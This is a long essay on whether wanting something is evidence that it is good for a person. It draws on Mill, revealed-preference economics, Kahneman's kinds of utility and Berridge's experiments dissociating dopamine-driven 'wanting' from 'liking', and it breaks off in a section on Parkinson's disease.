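# How far wanting something shows that it is good for you: incentive salience, affective forecasting and systems that learn from desire

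## Why a desire is taken as evidence that something is good

People usually treat wanting something as a sign that it would be good for them. They rarely state this inference, but they rely on it when they order the soup they want or ask what someone else wants for a present. Philosophers and economists have built theories on it, and psychologists have found cases where it fails. Much of the psychologists' evidence comes from two research programmes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed that desire for a reward can increase when liking for it does not. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson showed that people mispredict how future events will make them feel.

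A woman sits down after dinner and scrolls on her phone for an hour. She enjoys a few minutes of it, finds the rest dull and puts the phone away, but ten minutes later she reaches for it again. She desires it in the everyday sense of the word, which can combine a felt pull, an expectation of enjoyment and a judgement that the thing is worth having. Whether her desire shows that another hour would be good for her, in the sense of adding to her welfare (how well her life goes for her), depends partly on what welfare is. Philosophers disagree about whether it is pleasure, fulfilled desire or a list of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge. The answer can differ between these views, because an hour that gives little pleasure may still fulfil a desire.

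### Mill's argument and the economists' assumption

The best-known philosophical version of the inference is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wanted to show that happiness is desirable as an end. He conceded that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and he looked for something that could support claims about ends as the senses support claims about matters of fact. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people desire it. He concluded that because each person desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person.

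Critics of Mill's comparison usually object that "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) treats Mill's sentence as a principle of method, which makes it easier to defend. Eyesight is evidence even though it sometimes deceives people. On this reading, desire could be fallible evidence of value in the same way, and the open question is how often it misleads.

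Mill was arguing about ultimate ends, but he added a psychological claim that also applies to everyday desires, such as wanting to scroll on a phone. He held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one fact, so the strength of a desire always matches how pleasant the idea of its object is. He called any exception "a physical and metaphysical impossibility". He considered this a question of fact, which only self-observation and the observation of other people could settle. Because the claim concerns how pleasant the *idea* is, it allows a woman to find the thought of scrolling more pleasant than the scrolling itself, but it does not allow her desire to be stronger than the thought is pleasant.

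Mill separated the will from desire and observed that people keep doing things from habit after the original motive has gone, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. He wrote that what comes from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". If the woman reaches for the phone the second time merely from habit, Mill would not have counted it as evidence.

Economists start from choice instead of desire. The theory of revealed preference infers a set of tastes that would explain what people buy, given their budgets. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) points out that economists usually also assume that those tastes represent the person's true interests. Almost all economic analysis of welfare and policy relies on this assumption. Sometimes the assumption is harmless. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has shown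 a preference that deserves respect. The assumption seems much weaker when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Surveys find that workers on average think such shares are less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may show only that she has misjudged the risk.

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices tend to differ from their interests: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between now and later. Passivity can have a very large effect. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The two results are unlikely to both reflect the workers' considered view of saving.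 A video feed that plays the next clip unless the viewer stops it involves a similar passive choice.

Trade-offs over time raise a different problem, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. Suppose a person gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to anything later. An effort brings 4 units of discomfort when it is made and 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, both count half, so the effort is worth $-2 + 3 = 1$ and the person plans to make it. When the time comes, the discomfort counts in full, the effort is worth $-4 + 3 = -1$, and the person backs out. If the effort is putting the phone down at ten and the benefit is a rested morning, the woman reveals one preference at breakfast and the opposite one at night. We cannot tell from her choices alone which preference reflects her interests.

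Some economists hold a stronger view, that what a person would choose is by definition better for them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes a version on which one policy is better for a person than another if and only if that person would choose it. He rejects this and argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for a version of the opposing view that counts only informed preferences.

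A more modest position survives these objections better. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare economics needs only an evidential connection between preferences and welfare. Whatever welfare turns out to be, people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they care about their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions for choices to serve as this evidence. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what serves their well-being, and choose with their own well-being in view. Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic fails the first condition. A smoker who knows that she would be better off stopping, but smokes from weakness of will,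 meets the first two conditions but not the third. The third can also fail without any fault, as when a mildly hungry person gives a sandwich to a famished stranger.

Hersch doubts that this is enough to favour choices over other measures. To judge when the conditions hold, economists have to rely on common beliefs about what is good for people, such as that enjoyment helps and illness harms. The same beliefs can support life-satisfaction surveys or hour-by-hour reports of feeling. This matters in the phone case, where the woman's choices favour another hour but her report of the last one does not. The evidential account gives no general rule for ranking the two.

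The claim that desire is evidence of what is good is still the most useful one to test, because we can test it by examining how reliable desires are, without first settling what value is. Philosophers who liken desire to perception, or who see it as the product of learning from past rewards, have proposed reasons to expect desires to be reliable. Testing whether they are requires distinguishing several things that the word "want" can mean.

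### Four kinds of utility

"Utility" once meant pleasure and pain, as it did for the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In modern economics it means the weight an outcome has in a decision, which economists infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that both kinds of utility can be measured and that they can differ. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. An economist would conclude from his choices that the toasters are equally good, although anyone who heard him gasp would know that one is worse.

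They distinguish four kinds of utility. Decision utility is how strongly a person pursues an option, which shows in their choices or effort. Predicted utility is how good the person expects the outcome to feel. Experienced utility is how good it feels while it lasts, and remembered utility is how good it seems in retrospect.

All four apply to the phone. Suppose the woman rates her evenings from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). Before picking up the phone, she expects an hour of scrolling to be a 5 and an hour with the novel beside it to be a 7. If someone asked her every few minutes how she felt while scrolling, her answers would average 3. The next morning she remembers the hour as a 5. Decision utility shows in her choice of the phone over the novel, not in a rating.

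Experiments make it plausible that the woman would remember an hour that averaged 3 as a 5. Kahneman and colleagues report that people's ratings of a past episode roughly follow the average of its most intense moment and its end, and that its length hardly matters. The duration of colonoscopies varied widely among patients, but its correlation with how bad they later judged the procedure was only 0.03. If the best clip of the woman's hour was an 8 and the last few minutes were a 2, the average of the two is 5.

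Memories of this kind affect later choices. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, which contained all the pain of the shorter and some extra, though most could report the durations correctly. People who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always avoided the extra pain, so the mistake seems to come from choosing by memory. Past outcomes also shape expectations. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, call remembered utility perhaps the chief influence on what people expect from things they have tried before. So the woman may expect a 5 again tomorrow, and may still make this mistake after a hundred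 evenings of scrolling. This is an extrapolation, however, because the episodes in these experiments were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, as an evening online does.

The woman's ratings contain two gaps. She goes for the phone although she expects to like the novel more, and she expects her enjoyment to be a 5 but it turns out to be a 3. Gilbert and Wilson use "miswanting" for wanting something because of a mistaken forecast of how much one will like it. Berridge and Aldridge do not count that as irrational, because a person who chooses what she expects to like best has done as well as her information allows. They reserve the term "irrational miswanting" for cases in which decision utility exceeds predicted utility, so that someone pursues a thing beyond what she expects to get from it.

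Whether the irrational kind exists is an empirical question, and a more contentious one than whether people make bad forecasts. Desire normally matches predicted gain so closely that some researchers define it as the prediction itself. Berridge (2023) acknowledges this but argues that the two can separate completely. His explanation rests on incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes this pull as a form of decision utility. A change in bodily state, such as hunger or a drug's effect on the brain's dopamine systems, can raise it while remembered, predicted and experienced utility stay the same. If that is right, what Mill thought impossible does happen, at least for this kind of wanting. It may not hold for all wanting, because incentive salience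 can operate without awareness, and Berridge and Aldridge warn that it is not the same as ordinary conscious wanting. It may be one part of the woman's desire for her phone, while her expectations and judgements supply the others.

A record of how often she picks up the phone cannot show which gap is responsible, and the two gaps need different remedies. A more accurate forecast would help if she reaches for the phone because she expects the hour to be better than it will be, but it would do little if she already expects the hour to be poor.

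Neither gap proves that the hour was bad for her. She might have been waiting for news of a sick parent, not looking for enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues apply their analysis only where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, which they say is not always so. They also decline to draw a paternalist conclusion. Their findings weaken the argument that people's choices should be left alone because people generally know what is good for them, but not arguments from the value of freedom or the abuse of coercive power.

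### When a want carries information

Evidence can be fallible and still be worth having. How much it is worth depends on a comparison: how often people want the options that are good for them, against how often they want the ones that are bad. Invented numbers make this easy to see. Suppose that half of all options are good, and that people want 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 options they want 40 good ones and 20 bad ones, so the probability that a wanted option is good is

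$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{wanted}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The probability that the thing is good was 1/2 before anyone knew that the person wanted it. Learning that they want it raises the probability, even though people in this example want many bad things.

If a cue, such as a notification sound, now makes people want 90% of the options in both groups, they want 45 good ones and 45 bad ones, and the probability that a wanted option is good falls back to 1/2. Each want may well feel stronger than before, but it is no evidence that the option is good, because people would have been just as likely to want a bad one.

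Learning that such a cue was at work gives a person what epistemologists call an undercutting defeater. John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason for believing something. As the philosopher Matthew McGrath explains them, a rebutting defeater counts against the proposition itself, while an undercutting defeater counts against the connection between the proposition and the ground for believing it. Suppose a sheet of paper looks red, and then someone mentions that a red lamp is shining on it. The paper may still be red, but it would have looked red under that lamp anyway, so its look is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, the cue would have made the woman feel the want whether or not the next hour was going to be good. Learning about it takes away one reason for thinking that the hour will be good, but gives her no reason to think that it will be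 bad.

Defeat can also be partial. Suppose the cue accompanies half of the options in each group, and the woman cannot tell which. She then wants 85% of the good options and 65% of the bad ones, so wanting an option raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 57%. Her desires are still evidence, but probably weaker evidence than she thinks. A cue that made her want bad options more often than good ones would go beyond undercutting this evidence, because wanting an option would then count against it. If she wanted 90% of the bad options and only 60% of the good ones, the probability that a wanted option is good would be 40%.

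## Animal experiments that move wanting and liking separately

The cue that made people want good and bad options equally often was only an illustration, but experimenters can produce something like it in rats. They change an animal's brain or bodily state, then separately measure how hard it pursues a reward and how much it enjoys it. If the change makes the animal pursue the reward harder but doesn't affect its enjoyment, the extra pursuit is not evidence of extra enjoyment. In these experiments, wanting means incentive salience, and pursuit is the evidence for it.

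Few researchers expected wanting and liking to change independently. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues considered them "two semantic sides of the same psychological coin", a view close to Mill's. Most neuroscientists then accepted Roy Wise's proposal that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of rewards. If Wise was right, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying food, and an animal with extra dopamine should enjoy it more.

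### Reading liking from a rat's face

Researchers had usually measured reward in animals by choice, consumption or work, for instance by counting how often a rat pressed a lever for food. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that these all measure pursuit. They reveal liking only if animals pursue things exactly as much as they like them. Economists make a similar assumption when they infer people's interests from their purchases. Neither lever-press counts nor purchase records can test these assumptions.

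Taste reactivity is a separate measure based on facial expressions. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to hide or feign a reaction. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, and Grill and Norgren described related reactions in rats. Sugar water makes a rat stick out its tongue, rhythmically or to the side, and lick its paws. Bitter quinine makes it gape, shake its head, rub its chin on the floor and flail its forelimbs. In the standard test, an experimenter runs a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube over one minute, films its face from below, and counts the reactions in slow motion. The rat does not have to approach or choose anything, so the test works even on an animal that never seeks food.

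Berridge and Robinson argue that counts of a rat's facial reactions measure more than its willingness to swallow, because the two sometimes diverge. After a very large meal, a rat refuses more food and shows fewer positive reactions, but it does not start gaping at the food as if it were bitter. When healthy rats are short of sodium, they drink more salt water. Rats with damage to the central amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, do not drink more when short of sodium, but their faces still show the usual shift from disgust towards liking. The reactions also follow some of the changes that people report. Hungry people rate food as more pleasant but no sweeter, and hungry rats give more positive reactions.

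### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and the psychologist Terry Robinson used this test on rats that had lost most of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two parts of the striatum, deep in the forebrain. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and gave ten others a harmless solution. Two of the 28 died and four began to eat within a week. The other 22 ignored food and water, so the researchers fed them through a stomach tube to keep them alive. The published results come from the 12 rats that kept refusing food until the tests ended, 17 days after surgery.

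The 12 rats in this work had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Eight of them had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and three of those eight had lost more than 99% in both regions. The researchers analysed these subgroups separately. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the rats as having lost 98–99% in both regions, but only a few had lost that much.

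Judging by their facial reactions, the depleted rats liked sugar as much as healthy rats did, and they reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also gaped at quinine as often as healthy rats did. The eight with the most severe neostriatal losses gave more positive reactions to sugar than the healthy rats (5.9 against 3.3 on average), but the three with near-total losses in both regions showed no such increase.

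Two tests suggest that these faces are more than reflexes. The basic movements survive even when surgeons disconnect a rat's forebrain from its brainstem, so a depleted rat might lick its lips without enjoying anything. But a rat with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn to gape at a taste that has made it ill. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave eight depleted rats and seven healthy ones a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. After three pairings, both groups reacted to the drink with disgust. Among the three most depleted rats, aversive reactions rose in all three, while positive reactions vanished in two and persisted in the third. In the other test, the sedative diazepam, which makes food more palatable to rats, raised positive reactions in both depleted and healthy animals.

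The evidence that these rats had lost wanting is less clear than the evidence that they had kept liking. The researchers kept only animals that refused food, to test whether liking survives without wanting. Losing dopamine also impairs movement, although Berridge and Robinson note that such rats can still walk, chew and swallow under some conditions, yet don't use those movements to get food right in front of them. Three animals is also a small sample for a claim about near-total loss.

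Less drastic methods also support the finding, making it more secure than if it rested on those three rats alone. Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce the work rats do for food without making their facial expressions more disgusted. Some early experiments suggested that one such drug, pimozide, gradually lowered liking when a taste lasted for several minutes, but the laboratories involved could not replicate the crucial evidence when they re-examined it together. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* cites a study in which animals with an excess of one type of dopamine receptor became less willing to work for a reward but showed the same liking for it.

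### More pursuit without more liking

Dopamine depletion leaves animals liking food that they do not seek. The opposite case, in which an animal seeks something more than it likes it, is a bigger problem for treating desire as evidence of value. Berridge and Valenstein produced an early example by electrically stimulating rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating. Berridge and Robinson report that the rats ate avidly during the stimulation, but their facial expressions showed no more liking than before and, if anything, more disgust.

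Zhang and colleagues draw on a later experiment from Berridge's laboratory, which used a cue as the trigger. Rats learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, they learned that free pellets arrived after a light had been on for 30 seconds. The experimenters then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens and gave the rats access to the levers. No pellets came during this test, so the rats could not learn that sugar had become any better. While the light was on, they pressed the sugar lever at nearly four times the baseline rate without the light, and the pressing fell back when the light went off. Amphetamine had no such effect in rats that had received the light and the sugar at unrelated times.

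In a second group of rats, the experimenters tested whether the same doses changed liking for a bittersweet mixture of sugar and quinine. Positive reactions did not increase at any dose and showed a slight tendency to fall.

Raised expectations do not easily explain when the rats pressed the lever. If amphetamine had led them to expect better sugar, they should have pressed more throughout the test, because the lever was always there. They pressed much more only while they could see the light. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* lists such bursts among the signs that a cue has gained incentive salience, along with approaching the cue and working just to see it. The woman who ignores her phone until it buzzes, then reaches for it and loses interest when the screen goes dark, behaves similarly, but the pattern alone does not show that the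 cause is the same.

Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with high dopamine throughout their lives. A mutation left these mice with only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine after its release, and they had 70% more dopamine outside the cells of the striatum than normal mice. The researchers trained both kinds to go down a runway, at most 75 centimetres long, for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants paused an average of 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for normal mice, and turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5. They ran no faster than normal mice but reached the cereal sooner because they were less distracted on the way. They gave no more positive reactions to sugar water than normal mice did, and slightly fewer to the strongest solution.

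The mutants also learned the runway in fewer sessions, and by the end of training the normal mice were just as quick. Extra dopamine might therefore have helped the mutants learn rather than making the cereal more attractive. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) describes an experiment that separates these explanations. The researchers bred mice whose dopamine they could raise at a chosen time, trained them with normal dopamine levels, then raised the levels and tested them again. The mice performed better at actions they had learned for rewards, although the extra dopamine had come too late to help them learn those actions.

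### Where opioids raise liking

None of these ways of raising dopamine increased liking. The facial test can detect such an increase, since morphine in the nucleus accumbens makes rats give more positive reactions to sweet tastes. Berridge (2009), in *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards*, describes "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre where opioids amplify the pleasure of a taste. They are in the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring region that receives signals from it. Damage to the ventral pallidum can make rats react to sugar with disgust. The amphetamine injections that increased lever pressing went into much the same part of the nucleus accumbens as the morphine injections that raised liking, so the effect depends on the chemical as well as the place.

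In healthy rats, however, whatever raises liking tends to raise wanting too, while extra dopamine can raise wanting alone. Morphine, diazepam and hunger, for example, all make rats both like food more and eat more of it. Seeing a healthy rat enjoy a food is therefore fairly good evidence that it will seek more, but seeing it seek the food is weaker evidence that it will enjoy it.

### Attraction to a disgusting taste and a painful rod

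In most of these experiments the animals pursued something they had enjoyed before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could suddenly want something they had only ever found disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the depletion study.) Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, with a sound, a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater entered the rats' mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. The rats soon began nibbling the sugar lever and turning away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

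After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats overnight injections that mimic the signals of sodium deficiency, a state they had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers again, at first without any salt. The rats went straight to the salt lever on its first appearance, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change, so a general rise in excitement cannot explain the attraction. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal.

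The deficient rats also liked the salt when the experimenters later gave it to them, so this is not a case of wanting without liking. Their positive reactions were about 40 times as frequent as on any previous day, and more than 80% of them showed liking reactions even to the lever on its own. The rats' wanting (decision utility) no longer matched their memory of the salt (remembered utility), but it had changed in the same direction as how they would feel on tasting it (experienced utility).

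The rats' new desire was also a good guide to their interests, because a body short of sodium needs salt. Their memories of the taste would have kept them away from it. Wanting that responds to the body's current state can therefore carry information that past experience lacks, which counts in favour of treating desire as evidence. The amphetamine experiment relies on the same sensitivity to bodily state, but the drug changed that state without making the sugar any more useful or enjoyable.

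Some kinds of pursuit update more slowly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food and then changed the food's value, for example by making the rats ill after they ate it elsewhere. The rats often kept working as hard as before until they tasted the food again and found they now disliked it. Berridge and Robinson think this lever pressing depends on an expectation about the food, and the expectation was out of date. Rats in the salt experiment did not need to taste the salt again before their response to the lever changed, which suggests that a cue's pull and an expected value are separate influences on behavior.

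Animals can also be attracted to something harmful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used a light-sensitive protein to activate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat encountered a particular thing. Rats that received the stimulation with sugar came to pursue only sugar, and those that received it with cocaine pursued only cocaine. Rats that received it with a rod that delivered painful shocks repeatedly returned to the rod and shocked themselves. This doesn't prove that they wanted the rod without liking it, since the stimulation may have dulled the pain or felt pleasant. But the same stimulation drew rats to whatever the experimenters had paired it with, which suggests that an attraction produced this way is poor evidence that its object is good for the animal.

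### A formula for the pull of a cue

Zhang and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of such changes four years before the lever experiment. Part of their evidence came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which researchers used tones as cues and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum. In normal rats, the neurons fired strongly at the tone for sugar but not at the tone for salt. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly at the salt tone as at the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again.

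The model starts with $V$, the value an animal has learned to attach to a cue. It adds a positive number $\kappa$ (kappa), which stands for the animal's present state, such as hunger, fullness or the effect of a drug. When the state is the same as during learning, $\kappa = 1$ and the cue pulls exactly as strongly as its learned value. An appetite or a stimulant raises $\kappa$ above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. In its simplest form the model has two versions:

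$$\text{pull} = \kappa V \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{pull} = V + \ln \kappa.$$

The multiplying version covers rewards that become more or less attractive without changing from good to bad. Suppose a rat has learned to value a sugar cue at 1.3, and amphetamine then raises $\kappa$ to 3. The strength of the wanting that the cue triggers is now $3 \times 1.3 = 3.9$. The learned value is still 1.3, and the calculation doesn't change how much the rat expects to like the sugar or how much it likes the taste. This is an example of the irrational kind of miswanting, because decision utility is three times what predicted utility would justify.

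Multiplication cannot turn a repellent cue into an attractive one. With a learned value of −1.3 and $\kappa = 3$, the salt cue's value would fall to −3.9, and the cue would repel the rat more strongly. The additive version gives $-1.3 + \ln \kappa$, which is positive once $\kappa$ exceeds about 3.7.

| State factor $\kappa$ | Sugar cue, learned value 1.3, multiplied | Salt cue, learned value −1.3, added |
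|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | 1.30 | −1.30 |
| 3 | 3.90 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 5.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 0.31 |

Multiplying by a negative $\kappa$ instead would reverse the order of related rewards. For example, if three salt solutions had learned values of −0.3, −0.8 and −1.3 (invented numbers), multiplying by −3 would give 0.9, 2.4 and 3.9, and the solution the rat found most disgusting would become its favourite. Adding $\ln 5$, about 1.6, would give roughly 1.3, 0.8 and 0.3. All three would become attractive and the mildest would still be the best, which Zhang and colleagues consider more realistic.

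The model is better at describing these results than at predicting new ones. Nobody measures $\kappa$ independently in these experiments, and researchers choose whether to multiply or add based on whether the cue's value changes sign. Zhang and colleagues call the model an incremental step and leave open how a given state strengthens some cues and not others.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat learning as a third component of reward, alongside wanting and liking. In the most influential rival account, learning is what dopamine is for. Dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and the brain uses this error to correct its expectations. In the standard version, temporal-difference learning, the error is

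$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}},$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V_{\text{now}}$ and $V_{\text{next}}$ are the learned values of the present and the following situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. After each experience the animal adds a fraction of $\delta$ to its old estimate. McClure, Daw and Montague identified incentive salience with the learned value that results. If they were right, a cue would pull exactly as strongly as experience had taught the animal to expect.

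This account has trouble explaining the salt experiments. Suppose a rat values the salt cue at −1.3, salt is now worth +1.3 to it, and each taste corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error. Ignoring later rewards, the first taste produces an error of $1.3 - (-1.3) = 2.6$, which moves the estimate to −0.78. The next two tastes bring it to −0.36 and −0.03, and only the fourth makes it positive. But Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt at its new value.

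There is also good evidence for prediction errors. Dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself, as the theory implies, and Robinson and Berridge (2024) cite this discovery as one reason researchers gave up the idea that dopamine is pleasure. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ventral pallidum of rats that had learned to expect two cues in sequence and then sugar. In untreated rats, the neurons fired most at the first cue, which carried the most new information about the sugar.

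Amphetamine changed that pattern, and so did an earlier course of doses that had left the rats' dopamine systems oversensitive. The neurons now fired more at the second cue, starting the first time it was presented in the new state, but their response to the sugar did not change. The $\kappa$ model implies this because $\kappa$ acts only on the reward that a cue immediately announces. If the sugar is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first cue stays at 0.9 whatever the drug does, while the second rises from 1 to 3 when $\kappa$ is 3. The argument assumes that wanting peaks at the second cue. Zhang and colleagues support this assumption by noting that the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than during the first.

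Defenders of learning-based accounts could explain the salt result by supposing that the animal plans ahead with an internal map of its surroundings. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a planner of this kind, which can work out a reward's new value without the animal tasting it again. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a planner might pass the salt test. They object that wanting rises when a cue appears and fades when it goes, whereas an animal that had worked out that sugar or salt was worth having should not forget this every time a light went off. Planning also does not easily explain why a rat would gnaw a metal lever.

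Dopamine is not necessary for all reward learning. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice genetically altered to lack dopamine, which do little to seek rewards. When caffeine made them active through a different mechanism, they learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. This learning became apparent the next day, when a drug had restored their dopamine and they went after the food. Dopamine may still contribute to learning in normal animals. It could both carry a teaching signal and increase the pull of cues, but only the second role is needed to explain the experiments on wanting and liking.

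Other critics dispute what dopamine adds to pursuit. *Putting desire on a budget* reports John Salamone's finding that changing dopamine does not alter which food rats prefer when neither takes effort to get. It alters how much effort they will make for the better one. If so, dopamine affects how hard an animal will work more than how it ranks its options. That would change the explanation of the extra lever pressing, but the animals would still be working harder for a reward they liked no better.

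Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives a more general reason to doubt the dissociation between wanting and liking, which he calls "apparent". Genes that specify a reward have to make an animal both work for it and respond emotionally to getting it, and Rolls thinks it is more efficient for a single specification to do both. He describes incentive salience as conditioned approach to rewards, which dopamine controls and which can influence actions. His argument is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to agree most of the time, but it does not explain away the cases in which a drug or a mutation raised only one of them. In 2024, Robinson and Berridge reported that most researchers who study emotion in the brain had stopped equating dopamine with pleasure, although the two were describing the success of their own theory.

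### From facial reactions to felt pleasure

Because the experimenters chose which rats received amphetamine and when, they could show that dopamine *causes* extra pursuit without extra liking. A survey that found a weak correlation between wanting and enjoyment could not show this. But the conclusion depends on the measure of liking, and a rat cannot report how sugar feels. Its facial reactions might reflect an evaluation in the brain that never becomes conscious. Berridge and Robinson accept this possibility and argue that neither reward nor motivation has to be conscious. The lithium experiment shows that the facial reactions are more than reflexes, because they depend on the forebrain and follow what the rat has learned, but it cannot show that the rat feels anything. Anyone who thinks that only felt pleasure adds to welfare therefore needs evidence from people, who can say how much they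 want a drug or a milkshake and how much they enjoy it.

It is also unclear how often wanting exceeds liking when nobody interferes. In every clear case here, experimenters raised wanting alone with an electrode, a drug or a mutation. Hunger and sodium deficiency, which occur in nature, raised both wanting and liking. These experiments show that a cue can make an animal want something more without the thing becoming any better. They do not measure what share of an ordinary animal's wants arise in this way, and that share determines how far to lower the probability, calculated earlier, that a wanted thing is good.

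## Drug trials, patient studies and self-reports in humans

Researchers cannot destroy volunteers' dopamine neurons as they did with rats, so they have lowered dopamine for a few hours with special drinks, studied patients whose illness had already destroyed those neurons, and offered drugs to people who already used them. The results mostly agree with the animal work but are messier, and the clearest cases involve drugs or illness.

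### Lowering dopamine for a few hours

The body makes dopamine from two amino acids, phenylalanine and tyrosine. If a person fasts overnight and then drinks an amino acid mixture without these two, blood levels of both fall steeply and the brain makes less dopamine. Researchers at McGill University gave 14 healthy men amphetamine on three separate days, once after a complete mixture, once after the depleting one, and once after the depleting one plus L-dopa, which the body turns directly into dopamine. Depletion did not change how elated or energetic amphetamine made the men feel, or how much they said they liked it.

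Dopamine depletion did affect how the men played a game in which they learned by trial and error which numbers called for a button press. When a correct press won ten cents, the depleted men pressed at the wrong numbers more often, and L-dopa removed this deficit. When a correct press only avoided a loss, they did no worse than usual.

This is indirect evidence about wanting. The game measured how well cues for reward guided the men's responses, and depletion made no difference when the researchers asked whether the men would like the drug again. Earlier trials with the same method tested wanting more directly. Depletion reduced people's craving for cocaine and the amount of work they would do for alcohol, but it did not weaken the lift in mood from either drug. L-dopa did not reverse either reduction, which leaves some doubt about whether the loss of dopamine caused them. The McGill researchers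 suggest that L-dopa may restore the steady level of dopamine but not the brief bursts that craving may depend on.

Drugs that block dopamine receptors give a similar result for liking. Brauer and de Wit found that even a high dose of pimozide, a blocker also used in rat studies, did not stop amphetamine from making healthy volunteers euphoric.

However, people can pursue a reward less for reasons other than wanting it less. Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, gave 42 healthy adults either a dopamine blocker or a placebo and had them choose repeatedly between two options that differed in effort and reward. People on the blocker learned less accurately, and the effort they made no longer affected how fast they learned. Someone with less active dopamine may therefore pursue a new reward less because they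 have not learned what it is worth. This explanation is less likely when the reward is a drug they already know well.

### Parkinson's disease and its medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons over many years, and patients often become apathetic. Robinson and Berridge report that patients whom doctors considered unable to feel pleasure still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. But patients make less effort for rewards. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes a study in which unmedicated, early-stage patients squeezed a handgrip less hard than healthy people, particularly when the reward was small. Muscle weakness alone would not explain why the size of the reward mattered. *When the Scale Drops* describes another test, in which patients ranked foods much as healthy people did but showed less motivation to get them.

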